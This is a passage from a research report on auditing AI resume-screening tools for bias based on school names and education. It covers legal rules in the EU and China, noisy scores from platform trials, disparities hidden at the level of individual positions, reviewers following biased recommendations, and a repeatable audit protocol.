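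These are allegations, and neither complaint contains a matched-resume test of the software. Such a test could help either side. If swapping Morehouse for a comparable university left Workday's recommendations unchanged, Mobley would need another explanation for his rejections. The audits of other models don't predict the result, since the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Morehouse.

### Rules outside the United States

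The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

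The Act does not require developers to test the effect of school names, nor does it limit that effect. A developer might still have to examine school names if they stand in for sex or ethnic origin. European law addresses class more explicitly than Title VII does, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on "social origin" and property. But the Charter binds mainly public authorities, so it gives a rejected applicant little direct help against a private employer.

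China restricts the use of school names more directly. In October 2020, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a plan for reforming educational evaluation. Under the plan, the civil service, public institutions and state-owned companies are not to restrict applicants by university, study abroad or mode of study, either in job notices or in practice. They may still require a degree level that fits the job.

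A rule of this kind is easy to check in a job notice, where anyone can see a list of acceptable universities, but much harder to check in a language model, which may favour some universities without being instructed to. An inspector would have to swap the universities on matched resumes and compare the results.

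## From test prompts to working hiring systems

Most published audits send a resume and a job description directly to a language model. In an employer's hiring system, other software and people also handle the application, and each stage can change how much a degree or school matters.

| Stage | How it could enlarge the effect | How it could shrink the effect | Why a prompt test could miss this | Access the auditor needs |
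|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | It fails to recognise a degree, so the applicant seems to have none | It drops the school's name before scoring | The auditor supplies clean text | Permission to upload real files and see the parsed record |
| Recruiter filter | It excludes everyone without a certain degree | The recruiter removes education from the criteria | Excluded applicants never reach the model | The employer's settings and a log of changes |
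| Vendor scoring | Education has its own share of the score | The score covers only skills in the job description | The vendor uses a different prompt and model | A test account that returns scores, with version numbers |
| Cut-off | It turns a small gap into a rejection | Both versions of the resume clear it easily | The auditor sees scores but no decisions | The threshold, the raw scores and the final outcomes |
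| Human review | Reviewers follow the tool or share its preference | Reviewers read low-scoring applications properly | No reviewer takes part | The tool's recommendation and the reviewer's decision for each application |

A parser can create an education effect even if the model doesn't. Suppose an applicant has a French *licence*, which is roughly a bachelor's degree, and the parser doesn't recognise the word. A filter for bachelor's degrees would then reject her before the model scored her, and the model's scores would still look fair.

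According to the ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, the employers it spoke to mainly used automation for jobs with many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where applicants may have little experience. Education takes up much of a new graduate's resume, so an audit that uses only experienced applicants could understate the effect of education in practice.

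### Identical CVs with different scores

Anyone who opens an employer account can see some of these stages. For *Humanless Resources* (July 2026), researchers at Privacy International, a London campaign group, used free trials to test two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February.

In the tests described in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), researchers created ten identical openings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members wrote CVs describing their real careers and sent one copy to each opening, then ten copies to a single opening. They also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description.

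Identical CVs received different scores on both platforms. Manatal gave the same ChatGPT-written technologist CV 55% on one submission and 78% on another. Talenteria's scores for the ChatGPT-written legal officer CV varied by up to 0.44 points out of 10. Scripted answers repeated word for word to Talenteria's AI video interviewer scored from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal officer job.

The researchers then told Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6, send those who scored from 6 to 9 to an interview and offer the job to anyone who scored higher. Copies of one legal officer CV received scores on both sides of the threshold. Talenteria also didn't apply the rule reliably. Every technologist CV scored below 6, but the platform rejected only two, both with a score of 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. An auditor with only the scores and the threshold would have predicted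 many outcomes wrongly.

This much noise makes an education effect hard to find. If Manatal's scores for identical CVs had a standard deviation of 7 points, which is plausible given a spread of 23, the number of submissions needed for each version of one CV would be

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7² / 2² = 192

to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Chupilkin found a degree effect of about that size. Privacy International made ten submissions at a time, enough to expose the noise but far too few to measure a preference for a school.

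The tests did not isolate the effect of education, but one result is relevant. The ChatGPT-written technologist CV had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the degree should have been, yet still outscored the human-written CV, which named a real university. The two CVs differed throughout, and the ChatGPT version used vocabulary from the job description, so matching words may have outweighed the missing degree. The tools may also have counted the placeholder as a qualification. Replacing the degree entry in the human-written CV with the same placeholder, and changing nothing else, would help separate these explanations.

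Recruiters' settings also affect scores. Manatal lets a recruiter add or remove education levels and immediately recalculates every candidate's match. When Privacy International changed the language setting instead, asking for proficiency in any official UN language, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. The tool may have sensibly inferred that the applicant knew English, but a recruiter could hardly have predicted a ten-point increase. An auditor should therefore measure the education effect under each combination of settings that the employer uses.

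Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) replied that the trial results might not reflect its current product, which had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family. Its earlier version scored applicants on broad default criteria, including education, unless the customer changed them. The current version extracts more specific criteria from the job description. This might give a degree less weight if the description doesn't mention one and more if it does.

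Talenteria also lets some customers connect their own OpenAI account and choose a model. A candidate's degree or school could therefore affect results differently at two employers using the same product, so an audit of one employer's system would not show that the other's is unbiased.

### Positions that an average conceals

Auditors can't see real applicants through a trial account. Bommasani and colleagues had records from the vendor, pymetrics, covering 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics did not let the company edit or veto the research.

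The pooled recommendation rates met the four-fifths rule, but 82 of the 772 testable positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 15%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that recommends Black applicants often for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two rates offset each other when the results are combined. In the pymetrics data, grouping positions by broad occupation still hid nearly all of the disparities. Only architecture and engineering had a pooled ratio below 0.8.

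The study concerns race, and pymetrics scored how applicants played games, so it provides no evidence about how resume tools treat education. It does offer a lesson about method for education audits. Employers write their own job descriptions and choose their own filters, so an auditor should report the education effect for each position as well as each occupation. Two insurers hiring junior analysts through the same vendor could treat Dana's degree quite differently.

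Matched resumes make it easier to test individual positions, because an auditor can write as many as each position requires. Bommasani and colleagues could test at most about half of the positions for any one group, because they needed at least 30 applicants who had stated their race to test a position, and about 60% of applicants had not.

The records also show that rejections can accumulate when employers share a vendor. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. A resume tool that underrates a college could similarly lead several employers to reject that college's graduates, and an audit of a single employer would not reveal the pattern.

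### What reviewers do with a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works by having 528 people in the United States screen resumes for 16 occupations, half of them high-paid and half low-paid.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four candidates' work histories about equally strong. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants made their first choice unaided, then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The extremely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

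Choosing three of the four qualified candidates means choosing more from one group. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates.

| AI recommendation | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
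| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the tool was moderately biased, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, the probability of favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the tool recommended only the other group.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening. Taking the test first seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

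Real recruiters might resist the tool's recommendations more than the participants did. The candidates were equally strong, so participants did not have to accept a weaker candidate to follow the tool. In the extreme conditions, accepting its two recommendations was enough to decide which group had the majority. The participants were also paid online volunteers who would never work with the people they chose. But many recruiters do have to choose quickly among similar applicants.

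The experiment signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations, and did not test education. Reviewers might follow a recommendation biased by school even more readily than one biased by race, because many consider a good university a fair reason to prefer a candidate. To test this, researchers could keep the race signals constant, give equally strong candidates different schools, and randomise which schools the tool favours.

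An auditor with an employer's records can estimate how much of a gap survives review. Suppose the tool recommends a share p of one group and q of another, and reviewers interview a share a of the people it recommends and b of the rest. The gap in interview rates is

(p − q) × (a − b).

Suppose the tool recommends 50% of Columbia graduates and 40% of equally qualified Eastern Michigan graduates. If reviewers interview 60% of those recommended and 10% of the others, the interview rates are 35% and 30%, so review halves the gap from 10 percentage points to 5. If reviewers still interview 60% of those recommended but none of the others, the rates are 30% and 24%. Eastern Michigan graduates are then interviewed at 80% of the Columbia rate, the same ratio as in the tool's recommendations. These figures assume that reviewers ignore the school. If they also prefer Columbia, review can widen the gap.

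### Testing the remedies

An auditor should test a remedy in its own experiment, running the same base resumes through the changed tool and through the unchanged tool as a control. The auditor should measure how much the education effect falls and how often the changed tool still picks the better-qualified applicant from pairs with a known difference in qualifications. The second measure is needed because a remedy that made the scores random would remove the education effect but make the tool useless.

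If hiring software removes school names, the Columbia and Eastern Michigan versions of a résumé become identical, so the usual swap test can only catch names that the software missed. A better test leaves in other details tied to each school, such as its campus newspaper, and checks whether the scores still differ.

Companies that already redact resumes may not remove schools. Forthstar's *Automated Screening Notice*, for applicants to one employer, lists names, email addresses and photos as examples of what the company removes before AI scoring. According to the notice, the company also tries to remove anything else "prone to bias", which may or may not include a university. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an argument by Drage and Mackereth that vendors who claim to have removed race and gender from their models misunderstand the problem. Deleting a school has the same weakness, since other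 details can reveal similar information.

Redaction can also remove useful information. A grade is easier to interpret alongside the name of the school that awarded it, and some jobs require a degree from an accredited programme. For those jobs, the software could replace the school's name with a line confirming the accreditation.

Hiding education altogether also removes the degree level and field, so the tool can no longer distinguish an economist from a historian. It leaves a four-year gap before the first job, which a model could use as a sign that the applicant went to university. New graduates would probably suffer most, because they have little else to show.

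The main risk of hiding education is that the model treats a missing education section as no education. To check, an auditor can score three versions of Dana's resume: one with her degree, one with the education section hidden and one that says she has no degree. If the last two score the same, the model is probably treating every graduate whose education is hidden as a non-graduate. A separate yes-or-no check would still confirm that candidates have the degrees and licences the job requires by law or in practice.

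**Telling the model to ignore prestige** is the easiest remedy but probably the least dependable, because the model still sees the school. The evidence comes from tests of other traits. Instructions against discrimination did not remove the racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's realistic setting, and fairness instructions did not override name effects in the study of Japanese resumes.

Any extra sentence in a prompt might change the scores, so the auditor should compare the instruction with an irrelevant one of similar length. The auditor should also check for overcorrection, since the model might start marking Columbia down or discount Dana's economics degree along with the university that awarded it. Changing the field and the degree level under the new instruction would show whether relevant education still counts.

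Basu and Chakraborty eliminated flips in hiring decisions by having models extract criteria and then applying a fixed rule, though this made GPT-5.2 less consistent overall. In university admissions, prestige swaps flipped almost no decisions when models decided freely, but flipped 12.2% with this method.

A school's prestige can still bias the extraction. A model might record Dana's two years in claims as "strong" experience on the Columbia version and "adequate" on the other. The auditor should compare the extracted facts field by field and replace vague ratings with facts the model can count. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that fixed rules can't handle cases their designers did not foresee. An applicant with six years of experience and no degree would pass only if someone had written a rule for equivalent experience.

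A fixed rule that isn't given the school's name seems the best starting point for most employers. They can read the rule and deliberately change how much a degree counts. They still need evidence that the rule selects people who do the job well.

### A repeatable audit

A hiring system may change soon after it is audited. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and Iso and colleagues found that school type affected twice as many occupations in Llama 3.1 as in Llama 3. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated their audit because building resumes by hand could not keep pace with such updates. The following protocol borrows parts of their design and adapts them to education.

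1. **Prepare a fixed test set.** It should contain the base resumes, several schools of each type, harmless edits for the noise baseline and the employer's real job descriptions. Include unqualified applicants, as Yashwant and colleagues did, to catch a tool that promotes someone for the wrong reason. If a language model writes the resumes, use one from a different developer than the model that scores them, since a model may favour its own style.
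2. **Decide the analysis in advance.** Choose the smallest effect that would matter at the employer's cut-off, and write down how the analysis will treat ties, refusals and multiple positions.
3. **Run the whole system before anyone relies on it.** Upload files in the formats applicants use, keep the employer's filters and cut-off, and record the outcome after each stage. Test each position with its own settings separately.
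4. **Repeat a small part every month.** Send the same few dozen resumes and compare the scores with the noise baseline. Run the full audit again if they move further than noise would explain.
5. **Run the full audit after any known change.** This includes a new model, scoring prompt, parser, filter or cut-off, and a substantially rewritten job description. If the vendor can keep the old version running, score the same resumes on both versions in the same week.
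6. **Start again if the system changes partway through.** Otherwise, a difference between two schools could be a difference between two versions of the tool.
7. **Keep some resumes private.** A vendor could adjust its tool to pass a published test, and the published resumes could end up in a later model's training data.

The published report should include the dates, model and product versions, settings, schools, job descriptions and raw scores, with any real applicant's personal details removed. For each position, it should give the education effect with its uncertainty, the flips in each direction, the noise baseline and the difference in the final shortlist. It should also include results that show no effect, along with the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

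Yashwant and colleagues label each result pass, investigate or fail, using a strict threshold for researchers and a more relaxed one for executives and lawyers. Both are clearly marked, but readers in a hurry may remember only the verdict they prefer, so it is safer to choose a single threshold before seeing the results.

The report should also state who paid for the audit, what access the vendor gave and whether the vendor could block publication. Vendors have little reason to volunteer that access, and the audits New York City requires do not cover education. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other companies from sharing data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
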